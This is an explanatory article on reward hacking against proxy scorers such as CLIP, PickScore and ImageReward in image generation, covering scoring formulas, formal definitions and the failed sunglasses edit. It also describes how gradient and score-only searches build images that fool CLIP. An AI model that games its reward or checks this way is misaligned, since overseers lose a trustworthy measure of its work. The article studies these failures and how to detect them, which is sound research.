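# Reward hacking through proxy scorers such as CLIP similarity

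## How CLIP and other scorers turn an output into a number

A scorer is a trained model that takes an output, such as a picture or a paragraph, usually along with the request it answers, and returns a number. Developers use scorers because asking people is slow and costs money. The number stands in for the intended goal, such as a picture that shows what someone asked for or an answer that helps. When a program searches for outputs with higher scores, it may exploit the scorer's errors, so that the score rises while the outputs meet the intended goal no better, or worse, than before. Researchers call this reward hacking. The best-known scorer for pictures is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and which measures how well a picture fits a piece of text.

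Suppose someone wants a picture of a red bicycle leaning against a blue door. An image generator starts from random noise, so it produces a different picture on every run. A program has it make 100 pictures, gives each one to CLIP together with the sentence "a red bicycle leaning against a blue door", and keeps the picture that gets the highest number from CLIP. Whether the person gets the right bicycle and door depends on what that number measures.

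### CLIP's two encoders and the cosine

CLIP consists of two neural networks, called encoders. One turns a picture into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length (512 numbers in the ViT-B/32 version). Neither encoder receives the other's input, so the program compares the picture and the text only through their vectors.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the encoders on 400 million images and their accompanying texts from the web. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 pairs. Matching every image in the batch with every text gives just over a billion combinations, of which 32,768 are real. Training adjusts both encoders so that the vectors of real pairs point in more similar directions and those of false pairs in less similar ones, a method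 called contrastive training. The team had first tried training a model to predict each caption word for word, but it learned too slowly, so they switched to the easier task of identifying which text belongs to which image. CLIP is therefore trained to match images with whatever people on the web wrote next to them, and the training data contain no human judgments of whether a text describes its picture correctly.

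The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the image vector $u$ and the text vector $v$:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The bottom is the product of their lengths, and dividing by it makes the result depend only on direction. For example, if the vectors had just two entries, (0.6, 0.8) for the picture and (0.8, 0.6) for the sentence, the dot product would be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. Each vector has length √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the cosine is also 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. Vectors that point the same way give 1, vectors at right angles give 0, and opposite vectors give −1. CLIP similarity is this cosine, computed on CLIP's vectors for the picture and the sentence.

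In practice, a cosine similarity of 0.3 is a strong match in CLIP, and a correct caption scores only about 0.1 to 0.2 higher than a wrong one. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues gave CLIP ten famous paintings and their titles in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023). Each painting scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with its own title, and between 0.03 and 0.20 with the title of another. An image of random noise scored 0.12 to 0.18 against the same titles, about as well as a wrong painting.

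The training objective helps to explain why such a low figure is enough. For image $i$ in a batch, with all vectors scaled to length 1, the loss that training tries to shrink is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

where $x_i$ is the image vector, $y_i$ the vector of its own text, and the sum runs over every text in the batch. A matching loss runs from texts to images. The temperature $\tau$ is a number that CLIP learns along with everything else, and it ended up at 1/100. Dividing by 1/100 multiplies every cosine by 100, so a true caption at 0.30 outweighs a false one at 0.20 by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The true caption has to beat the others. It does not have to reach 1.

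In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that CLIP's image and text vectors occupy two separate regions of the space, which they named the modality gap. They traced the gap to the encoders' random starting weights, which put the two kinds of vector in different places, and to the contrastive loss, which keeps them there. That explanation is not settled. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) recounts later experiments that found neither the starting weights nor differences in the data to be the cause.

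### One similarity, several scales

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned the cosine into a grade for image captions. Most earlier metrics compared a machine's caption with captions that people had written for the same image. CLIPScore needs only the image and the caption:

$$\text{CLIPScore}=2.5\times\max(\cos(u,v),\,0)$$

The CLIPScore paper reports raw cosines from roughly 0 to 0.4 with ViT-B/32, and never a negative one. Multiplying by 2.5 stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1, though a score can exceed 1. The multiplier is meant to make scores easier to read, and the paper notes that it suits only ViT-B/32, since other versions of CLIP may spread their cosines differently.

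Papers report CLIP similarity on different scales, and the label often doesn't show which one. A cosine of 0.3 becomes 0.75 as a CLIPScore, which multiplies it by 2.5, and 30 if reported after CLIP's own multiplication by 100. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists average "CLIP" scores of 0.20 to 0.28 for six image generators. These are raw cosines, equivalent to CLIPScores of 0.51 to 0.69. A rise from 0.28 in one paper to 0.69 in another may therefore reflect only a change of scale. The scale doesn't matter within a single search, because multiplying every score by 2.5 doesn't change which image ranks first.

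### Other scorers

CLIP similarity measures only how well an image matches a text. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes an aesthetic predictor, a linear model on top of CLIP's image vector that predicts how people would rate a picture on a scale from 1 to 10. The predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, so it can give a top score to an attractive photograph of a cat when the prompt asked for a bicycle.

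Several scorers learn from human choices between pictures. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) created PickScore in *Pick-a-Pic* by fine-tuning a larger CLIP model, CLIP-H, on more than 500,000 choices by users of a web app. The second version of the Human Preference Score (HPS) is also a fine-tuned CLIP. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) built the third version on a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) and trained it on 1.17 million comparisons. Xu and colleagues built ImageReward from BLIP, another image-text model, and trained it on about 137,000 comparisons by hired annotators.

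These preference scorers share most of a recipe, which came from text. A text reward model is a language model that learns from people's choices between two answers to the same request and then gives any answer a number. The standard formula, for images and texts alike, turns the gap between two scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ into a probability that people prefer the first output:

$$P(\text{first preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

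A score gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring output is preferred, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the scorer until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Only gaps affect the probabilities, so the scores have no natural zero, and a negative ImageReward score is not in itself a bad sign.

Other scorers use question answering. *TIFA* (2023) describes a score that is the share of multiple-choice questions, generated from the prompt, that a question-answering model gets right from the image. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) describes VQAScore, which uses a single yes-or-no question, "Does this figure show" followed by the text. The score is the probability that the model gives to "Yes". CLIP's image encoder processes the picture independently of the text, but VQAScore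 puts the image and question through one model together, which Lin and colleagues regard as an advantage for prompts about relations and counts.

An AI judge is a language or vision-language model that is given grading instructions and writes a verdict. *MINOS* (2025), for instance, instructs the judge to write a short analysis of a generated image and then rate the image from 1 to 5. Because this scale has only five grades, many outputs will tie. An AI judge needs no training on preferences, and a developer can change what it grades by editing the instructions.

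*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared how well several preference scorers predict people's choices on ImageReward's test pairs, where guessing gives 50%. CLIP matched the human choice 57.1% of the time, PickScore 61.6%, ImageReward 65.1%, HPSv2 65.7% and HPSv3 66.8%. Xu and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another on only 65.3% of pairs, so the newer scorers predict a person's choice about as well as another person would, at least on the ordinary output of image generators.

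### What people do with the number

Scorers have three main uses, which put very different amounts of optimization pressure on the score. One is filtering data. LAION, a group that publishes open datasets, collected pairs of images and texts from the web. It dropped every pair with a CLIP similarity below 0.3, a threshold it chose after people had inspected examples, according to *LAION-400M* (2021). For the group's larger successor dataset, *LAION-5B* (2022) gives cut-offs of 0.28 for English texts and 0.26 for the rest. The aesthetic predictor was also used to filter data for the first Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, which trained on pictures with a predicted rating of 5 or more.

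Scorers are also used to evaluate finished systems, where errors matter more. When Xu and colleagues ranked six generators by average CLIP similarity, Stable Diffusion 1.4 came first, although their human raters had ranked it fourth. The top four averages were within 0.008 of one another.

The third use, in which the score becomes the target of optimisation, is the one that leads to reward hacking. A filter mostly scores pictures that nobody made for CLIP, and an evaluation scores whatever a generator produces, but an optimiser searches for any output that scores highly. CLIP similarity is still used as a target five years after CLIP's release. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) lists the plain cosine among its training rewards, alongside HPSv2.1 and PickScore. Because a score is weak evidence of success once it has been the target, some developers reserve other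 scorers as held-out measures. In one experiment in *Faster and Better Alignment for Flow Matching Models via Step-aware Advantages* (2026), PickScore and CLIP supply the training reward, while HPSv2.1, ImageReward and one other scorer are used only for evaluation.

An optimiser also needs something to change, which in the bicycle example is only the choice among samples. This method is called best-of-n. Kirstain and colleagues tried it with 100 pictures per prompt. People preferred PickScore's top-scoring picture to CLIP-H's in 71.3% of comparisons, and to a single picture from the unaltered prompt in 71.4%. So selecting by score can serve the intended goal.

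A program can instead alter the picture, either pixel by pixel or through the latent code, a shorter list of numbers that the generator expands into a picture. *CARINOX* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the random noise from which the generator starts. Prompt optimisation leaves the generator unchanged and searches for the wording that scores highest. A developer can also change the generator's weights, which affects every picture it makes afterwards. If the scorer's own weights stay fixed during the search, it is called a frozen scorer, and any error it contains remains throughout.

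### Gradients, reinforcement learning and KL divergence

How fast a search finds high scores depends on its access to the scorer. With the scorer's weights, a search program can compute a gradient, which shows whether making each pixel slightly brighter would raise or lower the score, and by how much. The program then adjusts all the pixels at once to raise the score, and repeats the process. Without the weights, the program has score-only access, so it must submit a candidate, read the score, and guess what to try next.

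Freiberger and colleagues used both methods to make one image that would score well with all ten painting titles. The gradient search adjusted the image directly over 1,000 steps. The score-only search ran for 18,000 rounds with about 31 candidates in each, or about 558,000 in total. To keep the task manageable, it worked on a latent code of 7,056 numbers instead of the full image's 338,688. The gradient search still reached higher scores.

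Gradients also have limits. Adjusting the starting noise or the generator's weights requires passing the gradient back through the generator as well as the scorer. Many generators remove noise in dozens of steps, over which the gradient can shrink to nothing or become extremely large, so Kasaei and colleagues used one-step generators. Prompts are difficult to adjust with gradients because they are made of words, which can't be changed by small amounts.

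Reinforcement learning does not use the scorer's gradient. The generator makes several pictures for a prompt, the scorer grades them, and the program changes the generator's weights to make pictures like the better-scoring ones more probable and pictures like the others less probable. After thousands of rounds, the generator has shifted towards producing whatever scores well. The score is called the reward in this setting, hence "reward hacking". *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) lists both direct fine-tuning with the scorer's gradient and reinforcement learning from its scores as methods in current use.

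Left to itself, such training can carry a generator a long way from where it began. Developers measure the distance with the KL divergence, which compares how probable each output is now with how probable it was at the start:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})=\sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

Here $p$ is the trained model and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. For example, a generator might be able to make only two pictures, A and B, and start out making each half the time. Before training, the KL divergence is 0. If training raises A's share to 90%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. At 99%, it is about 0.64.

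Many training methods subtract this distance from the reward, maximising the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, where the developer picks $\beta$. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, the best policy without a penalty is to make A every time. With $\beta$ = 1, the best policy makes A about 73% of the time, and with $\beta$ = 0.1, more than 99.9% of the time. A smaller $\beta$ permits more optimisation pressure, the general term for how hard a search pushes the score up, whether through more candidates, more steps or a larger departure from the starting model. The penalty for shifting from B to A is the same whether A is the better picture or its score is just too high.

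## When a rising score counts as reward hacking

*FASTER* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for editing an existing picture using a scorer as the guide. A small network, trained from scratch for each picture, changes the picture's latent code to raise the score. One test used CLIP similarity as the score for a request to add sunglasses (the paper calls it CLIPScore but leaves out the multiplication by 2.5). Optimisation raised the similarity from 0.223 to 0.356, but no sunglasses appeared in the picture.

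The team then ran the same editor with a different guide, an image generator that uses a description to predict how to remove noise from a picture. The editor compared the generator's predictions for a description of the original picture with those for a description of the desired picture, and changed the picture in the direction of the difference. This time the sunglasses were plainly visible, but CLIP similarity reached only 0.271.

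The failed edit is a case of reward hacking because the optimiser raised CLIP similarity without bringing the picture any closer to the intended goal of showing sunglasses. Recognising this also requires a held-out measure, one that played no part in the optimisation, and here looking at the picture is enough. On CLIP similarity alone, the failed edit scores 0.085 higher than the successful one.

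For larger tests, Zhou and colleagues used other scorers as held-out measures. On 300 requests to change a face, optimising CLIP similarity gave their method the highest similarity of the seven methods compared. It also had the highest ImageReward score but the second-lowest HPSv2 score. The sunglasses edit is only one picture, and since the held-out measures disagree, these averages don't show that hacking was the usual result.

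In another experiment, the editor optimised ImageReward, and CLIP similarity was among the held-out measures. With a moderate weight on the reward, extra steps could raise ImageReward while the other scores held up or recovered. The largest weight added little to ImageReward, and HPSv2, CLIP similarity and the predicted aesthetic rating all fell with more steps. Zhou and colleagues call this reward hacking, though the curves average only three pictures. CLIP similarity was a useful check here because the editor wasn't optimising it.

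Definitions differ on how bad the result must be. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reserves the term for optimisation that makes the true objective worse, and Hong and colleagues define it in much the same way for image generators. This definition would exclude the sunglasses edit unless the picture got worse in some other way. The broader definition also counts cases where the true objective simply doesn't improve, so it suits a user who asked for sunglasses and didn't get them.

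### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition in this area. It concerns policies, meaning rules that determine how a system behaves, such as a robot's cleaning plan or the weights of an image generator. Write $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ for the average score that policy $\pi$ earns and $J_{\text{goal}}(\pi)$ for how well it serves the intended goal. The proxy is hackable if there are two available policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

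$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)>J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{goal}}(\pi)<J_{\text{goal}}(\pi')$$

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point, but the proxy gives a point only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 point from the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen earns 0 from the proxy but is worth 2 to the owner. The proxy and the goal rank the two plans in opposite orders, so the proxy is hackable. They also rank the two sunglasses edits in opposite orders.

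Leaving something out of a proxy doesn't always make it hackable. Suppose a cleaning robot's proxy gives a point for the attic and a point for the bedroom, and ignores the kitchen. As long as the robot follows a fixed plan, a plan with a higher proxy score is never worse than its rival under the true reward, though it may be no better.

This safety disappears if the robot may act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic has a proxy score of 1 and a value of 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic with probability one half, averages 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 in value. The proxy therefore ranks the first robot higher, although the second is more valuable. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that, over the set of all policies that may randomise, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the goal does, or if either the proxy or the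 goal gives every policy the same value. Image generators also randomise, and no trained scorer is likely to rank all possible generators correctly. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable.

A hackable proxy can still be useful. Hackability requires only that the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and a search may never move from the better policy to the worse one. PickScore is surely hackable in this sense, yet when Kirstain and colleagues used it to choose among 100 pictures, people preferred the results. A policy with a low score and excellent results also makes a proxy hackable, even if no search for high scores would come near it. Skalse and colleagues call their own condition arguably too strict.

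*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking relative to a base policy, from which optimisation starts. The proxy must correlate with the goal across the base policy's behaviour, and the optimised policy must serve the goal less well than the base policy did. The first condition excludes absurd proxies, such as the exact negative of the goal, since optimising one would give terrible results but would hardly count as reward hacking. The second sets a threshold, without which any mediocre result might count.

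One test case is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed means shorter commutes. Training on speed alone taught the self-driving cars to block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the highway flowed freely while the cars behind them stood still. The true reward, the negative of total commute time, fell from about −2,300 to −57,000.

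If only the sunglasses matter, the failed edit doesn't meet Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because the picture had none to begin with and the edit couldn't make it worse. It easily fits Skalse and colleagues' definition. Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold is more practical for deciding whether to run an optimiser at all, since a policy that falls below it is worse than doing nothing. But their definition excludes many cases where the optimiser raises the score without improving the result.

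None of these definitions requires intent. Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" to mean any search that tends towards higher proxy scores, whether or not it finds the highest. One of their examples is a circuit produced by artificial evolution, which picked up radio signals from the oscillators of nearby computers instead of generating its own. Artificial evolution varies circuits and keeps the ones that score well, with no plan to cheat. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) adds that reward hacking often consists of optimising an objective exactly as its designers wrote it. The sunglasses editor also had no intent to cheat, although the word "hacking" suggests it, because it was only following a gradient.

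### Errors, luck and trade-offs

An adversarial example is an input built to make a model err. Freiberger and colleagues made one when they optimised an image to match ten painting titles at once. They meant to fool CLIP, so the high score was not reward hacking. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to find poor answers that a reward model scores highly, so that they could retrain the reward model on them. The same answers would have been the product of reward hacking if they had turned up while a developer was trying to make a chatbot more helpful, because the two cases differ only in the purpose of the search.

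A scorer can also be wrong when no one is optimising against it. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of generated pictures, in which one picture had visible defects, such as distorted objects, and the other did not. HPS gave the clean picture the higher score in 108 pairs, just over half, and the aesthetic predictor did so in only 84. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) uses a similar test, in which one picture fits the prompt and the other is more typical of its subject but wrong. Tests like these measure errors on a fixed set of pictures rather than errors found by optimising the score.

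Luck can also raise a score. Suppose a program tries 200 prompts and judges each by a single picture. A prompt whose pictures average 0.28 may happen to produce one that scores 0.32 and win. When the program generates new pictures from that prompt, the score will tend to fall back towards 0.28. A prompt that exploits an error in CLIP can keep its high score on every new batch, so generating new pictures helps separate luck from hacking, though confirming the exploit takes a held-out measure. Rescoring the old picture doesn't help because a frozen CLIP model gives the same picture the same score every time.

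Users sometimes agree to losses in exchange for a higher reward. Zhou and colleagues' editor has an objective with three weighted parts: the reward, closeness to the original picture, and how plausible the result is according to the generator. A user who raises the weight on the reward accepts that more of the original will change, so if a man's hair shifts slightly as he begins to smile, that is a trade-off the user agreed to. It would be hacking if the reward rose because of changes that no one would recognise as a smile. Almost any loss can be described as a trade-off afterwards, which is a good reason to write down the goals and their weights before starting.

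### Richer pictures with lower scores

The "scoring paradox" that Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* is a useful test of these distinctions. They found that a richly detailed picture can score lower than a plain one against the same short prompt.

Language models expanded 360,000 short prompts from the Pick-a-Pic dataset with details of style, lighting and setting, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large made a picture from each longer prompt. Pick-a-Pic already held pairs of ordinary pictures with a record of which one a user had preferred. Each prompt therefore had three pictures, in an assumed order from best to worst: the one made from the longer prompt, the preferred ordinary one and the rejected ordinary one. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each scorer ranked the supposedly better picture higher. Guessing would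 give 50%.

| Scorer | Preferred over rejected | Refined over preferred | Refined over rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3 | 52.8 | 63.8 | 60.3 |
| ImageReward | 64.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 | 63.8 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 50.9 | 77.8 | 75.8 | 68.2 |
| HPSv2 | 67.0 | 71.6 | 80.0 | 72.9 |
| PickScore | 74.8 | 75.4 | 86.9 | 79.0 |

CLIP's 52.8% for the refined picture against the preferred ordinary one is close to chance, which shows indifference more than a bias towards plain pictures. But the refined pictures also came from a newer generator, which may have offset a penalty for detail. Ba and colleagues removed that complication in a second experiment by giving 800 short prompts and their refined versions to each of six generators. CLIP similarity was lower for the refined pictures in all six, falling from 0.336 to 0.309 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.333 to 0.326 with FLUX.1-dev.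 PickScore and HPSv2 also fell, but only slightly. The aesthetic predictor's rating rose in all six.

The explanation that Ba and colleagues offer comes from information theory. They divide the information in a picture $v$ into the part it shares with the text $t$, written $I(v;t)$, and everything else, written $I(v|t)$, which includes texture, atmosphere and any objects the text leaves out. They then propose that

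$$\text{CLIP}(v,t)\approx\frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\bigl(I(v;t)+I(v|t)\bigr)}}$$

Suppose the text contains 10 units of information. A simple picture that shows 8 of them and adds 8 others would score 8/√(10 × 16), or 0.63. A more detailed picture that shows 9 and adds 27 others would score 9/√(10 × 36), or 0.47. The more detailed picture shows more of the text's content but scores lower because the extra detail increases the denominator.

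The formula is a heuristic. Ba and colleagues assert it with an "approximately equal" sign and don't derive it from how CLIP works. There is a known result about what CLIP's kind of training aims for, and it looks different. According to *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024), the similarity that minimises the contrastive loss is, up to a constant,

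$$\ln\frac{p(v,t)}{p(v)\,p(t)}$$

This quantity, the pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of how often a picture and a text occur together divided by how often they would do so by chance. It has no square root and no separate penalty for detail. CLIP can't reproduce it exactly because a cosine has to lie between −1 and 1, which, as *A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) points out, doesn't cover the range of values that the logarithm takes.

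The logarithm might still penalize crowded pictures for another reason. For a fixed prompt, it ranks pictures by how likely that prompt is to accompany them. A crowded picture fits many different captions, which leaves less probability for any particular short one. This is also a guess, but it is based on what CLIP learned from rather than on an assumed formula.

Whichever explanation is right, the refined pictures show scorer error without reward hacking. The language models rewrote the prompts to get richer pictures, and nobody was optimising CLIP similarity, which went down. The error becomes harmful when a developer optimises CLIP similarity. The rich picture and the plain one are then a reversed pair of the kind Skalse and colleagues describe, and optimisation favours stripping out detail. Ba and colleagues argue that the harm depends on the generator. An older generator that often omits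 what the prompt asks for may gain more from a better match than it loses in richness, while a newer one has little left to gain. When they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on CLIP's score, its output collapsed.

All this assumes that the refined pictures are better, an assumption Ba and colleagues built into the dataset. Experts checked 1,000 items, but only for whether the prompts and pictures met the requirements, not for which pictures people liked. Another result gives the assumption some indirect support. The team trained a scorer on the assumed order and used it to train a generator. In a study with ten annotators, they report, the new generator's pictures won 71% of comparisons with the original's. Even so, someone who wanted a simple icon might well prefer the picture that CLIP scores higher.

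### Whether taste leaves a goal to miss

If people want different things from a picture, one could object that there may be no intended goal that a score could fail to measure, and that "reward hacking" may be just a name for results the speaker dislikes.

The objection fails for many requests because they hardly involve taste. The picture either has sunglasses or it doesn't. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports that raters who compared two captioned images agreed 95% of the time on which caption fitted its image better, though many of the comparisons were easy. In the study of prototypicality bias, six annotators judged only whether pictures fitted a prompt. Their average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.68, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.41 to 0.87.

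People agree less about which picture they prefer, but still far more than they would by chance. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three annotators compared 400 pairs of pictures, and when two annotators both chose a picture, they chose the same one 83.8% of the time. Agreement looks weaker when ties count as a third answer, with a kappa of 0.49. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026) reports that all three raters agreed on 73.8% of 160 pairs, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random. Xu and colleagues' figure of 65.3% is much lower, perhaps because their annotators had harder choices to make.

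In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators made aesthetic judgements in two ways. When they compared items in pairs, each person's ranking correlated with the group's at between 0.78 and 0.92. When they gave marks out of 5, one annotator's average was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. Much of the apparent disagreement about taste may therefore be disagreement about what a 3 means, which comparisons avoid.

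Real differences in taste remain, and they affect what the goal can be. A developer who serves one person can ask that person, while one who serves millions can aim for pictures that more of them prefer. The developer can still miss that goal, even though individuals disagree. If a score has climbed steeply but raters choose the optimised picture over the original only half the time, the raters as a group are no better off. Divided taste makes such a failure harder to detect. With 100 independent comparisons, the margin of error on a 50% result is about ten percentage points either way, so a modest loss could easily go unnoticed.

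## Why CLIP similarity can rise without the picture matching the words

CLIP similarity compares an image vector with a text vector, and an optimiser that changes the picture controls the image vector. Making the picture show what the text describes turns the image vector towards the text vector, but other changes can do this too, including some that people can't see. In the failed sunglasses edit, the optimiser found changes that raised the similarity without showing what the text described.

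### Many small pixel changes add up

The ViT-L/14 version of CLIP takes a picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. That makes 150,528 numbers. Let $g_i$ be the gradient for number $i$, meaning how much the similarity $s$ rises per unit of increase in that number. For small changes $\delta_i$, the effects simply add:

$$s(x+\delta)\approx s(x)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

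Suppose no number may change by more than a step $\epsilon$. The similarity rises most if every number with a positive gradient goes up by $\epsilon$ and every number with a negative gradient goes down by $\epsilon$. Each term in the sum is then $\epsilon|g_i|$, so

$$\Delta s\approx\epsilon\sum_i |g_i|$$

On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the smallest step in an ordinary image file is 1/255, which is too small to notice. If the gradients average 0.0001 in size, a figure chosen only for illustration, changing one number by one step raises the similarity by 0.0000004. Changing all 150,528 numbers raises it by 150,528 × 0.0001 ÷ 255, or about 0.06. A correct caption scores only 0.1 to 0.2 higher than a wrong one, so two or three such steps could close the gap if the gradients stayed about the same size.

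Random changes of the same size barely affect the score, because the rises and falls almost cancel. If all the gradients are equally large, the typical effect is 0.0001 ÷ 255 × √150,528, or about 0.00015, nearly 400 times smaller than when every change raises the score. A lot of camera noise can therefore have little effect on a picture's score even if an optimiser could easily raise it.

In an early demonstration, Liu, Gong and colleagues (*FuseDream*, 2021) took a single gradient step of this kind on an ordinary photograph and got a picture that looked almost identical but had a much higher CLIP similarity.

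They then tried to turn a dog into a cat. This time the optimiser could change the picture only through the latent code of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled categories. The text was "A photo of a cat", and the search started from a code that produced a dog. The similarity rose and the colours shifted slightly, but the picture still showed a dog. Restricting the search to pictures that BigGAN could generate didn't prevent the hack, because the optimiser found a high-scoring picture close to the original dog before it found a cat.

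Liu and colleagues' remedy, AugCLIP, scores many altered copies of the picture and takes the average:

$$s_{\text{AugCLIP}}(T,I)=\mathbb{E}_{I'\sim\pi(\cdot|I)}\bigl[s_{\text{CLIP}}(T,I')\bigr]$$

Here $T$ is the text, $I$ the picture, and $I'$ a copy with random alterations drawn from $\pi$. The alterations shift, resize or recolour the copy, or blank out part of it. This helps because a shift of a few pixels, for example, moves each small change $\delta_i$ onto a different pixel, whose gradient may have the opposite sign, so the sum shrinks towards the result for random noise. A picture of a real cat still shows a cat after a shift, and CLIP learned from pictures with varied framing and colour, so that picture's score should fall much less.

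When the score was AugCLIP, which averages the similarity over altered copies of the picture, the same search turned the dog into a white cat. Optimising AugCLIP raised plain CLIP similarity about as much as optimising plain similarity directly, but optimising plain similarity didn't raise AugCLIP by a similar amount. A developer who optimises plain similarity can therefore use AugCLIP as a warning sign that takes little computation, though it relies on the same model and will share many of its errors.

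Liu and colleagues also ran a larger comparison on 30,000 captions from COCO, a set of photographs with captions written by people. For each picture, a model had to pick the true caption from a set that also held 99 random ones. They ran the test once with CLIP and once with an older retrieval model. The table gives the percentage of true captions found.

| Pictures | What the generator was built to satisfy | Found by CLIP | Found by the older model |
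|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | Nothing | 82.8 | 68.6 |
| BigSleep | CLIP | 91.9 | 28.8 |
| FuseDream | AugCLIP | 98.5 | 66.1 |
| DM-GAN | The older model | 65.5 | 91.9 |

BigSleep, an earlier program that also searches BigGAN for high CLIP similarity, scored higher than real photographs on CLIP's test but far below them on the older model's. DM-GAN, whose training rewarded success with the older model, scored higher than photographs on that model's test but well below them on CLIP's. FuseDream scored higher than photographs on CLIP's test and nearly matched them on the older model's, which its search did not use. This result can't be attributed to AugCLIP alone, because FuseDream also picks its starting points from 10,000 random codes and searches from several at once.

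### One meaningless image for ten paintings

In FuseDream's dog example, the optimiser stayed close to a normal picture, but without that restriction it can move much further away. When Freiberger and colleagues searched for one image to match ten painting titles, they maximised the lowest of the ten scores so that no title would score much lower than the others. The gradient search produced an image that means nothing to a human viewer but scores 0.54 or 0.55 with every title, whereas no real painting scores above 0.33 with its own title.

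The score-only search reached 0.32 to 0.38, which matched or beat the paintings, though by a much smaller margin. A third search started from an ordinary picture and could change each pixel value by at most 15 on a scale of 0 to 255. It reached 0.45 to 0.49, and the result still looked like a picture, with some unnatural patterns on top.

Freiberger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 ImageNet labels. The image from the gradient search outscored 99.92% of the test photographs that belonged to those labels, and the image from the score-only search outscored 97.92%. The gradient image also outscored 87.3% of the genuine photographs for the 975 labels that the search had not used.

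Related meanings explain some of this spread. When Freiberger and colleagues optimised an image for half of a list of dog breeds and other dog terms, the image scored nearly as high on the other half. Lists of vegetables, vehicles and musical instruments gave similar results. But one image also matched both "Guernica" and "Girl with a Pearl Earring", which have little in common apart from being titles of paintings. The researchers attribute that match to the modality gap, the separation between the regions where CLIP places images and texts.

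### How the modality gap leaves room for such images

Liang and colleagues measured a distance of 0.82 between the centre of CLIP's image vectors and the centre of its text vectors. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is $2(1-\cos)$. Its average over matching pairs can't be less than the squared distance between the centres, which is 0.67, so the average cosine of a matching pair can't exceed 1 − 0.67/2, or about 0.66. Real pairs average far less, so the distance between the centres accounts for only part of their low scores.

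Caption embeddings also lie close together. Liang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.51 between pairs of captions, even when they described different things. A vector pointing in the captions' average direction would have an average cosine of √0.51, or about 0.71, with them. (That cosine equals the length of the average of the captions' unit vectors, which is the square root of their average cosine with each other.) On average, such a vector would score more than twice as high with a caption as a good photograph does with its own. Photographs don't produce such a vector because the image encoder places them in a separate region.

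Freiberger and colleagues hypothesize that images unlike any photograph can leave that region and come closer to the texts. The picture with small pixel changes supports this. It looked like the original to a person, but the cosine similarity between the two in CLIP's space was 0.29. That is lower than the average of 0.47 that Liang and colleagues found between pairs of different pictures, though not necessarily with the same version of CLIP.

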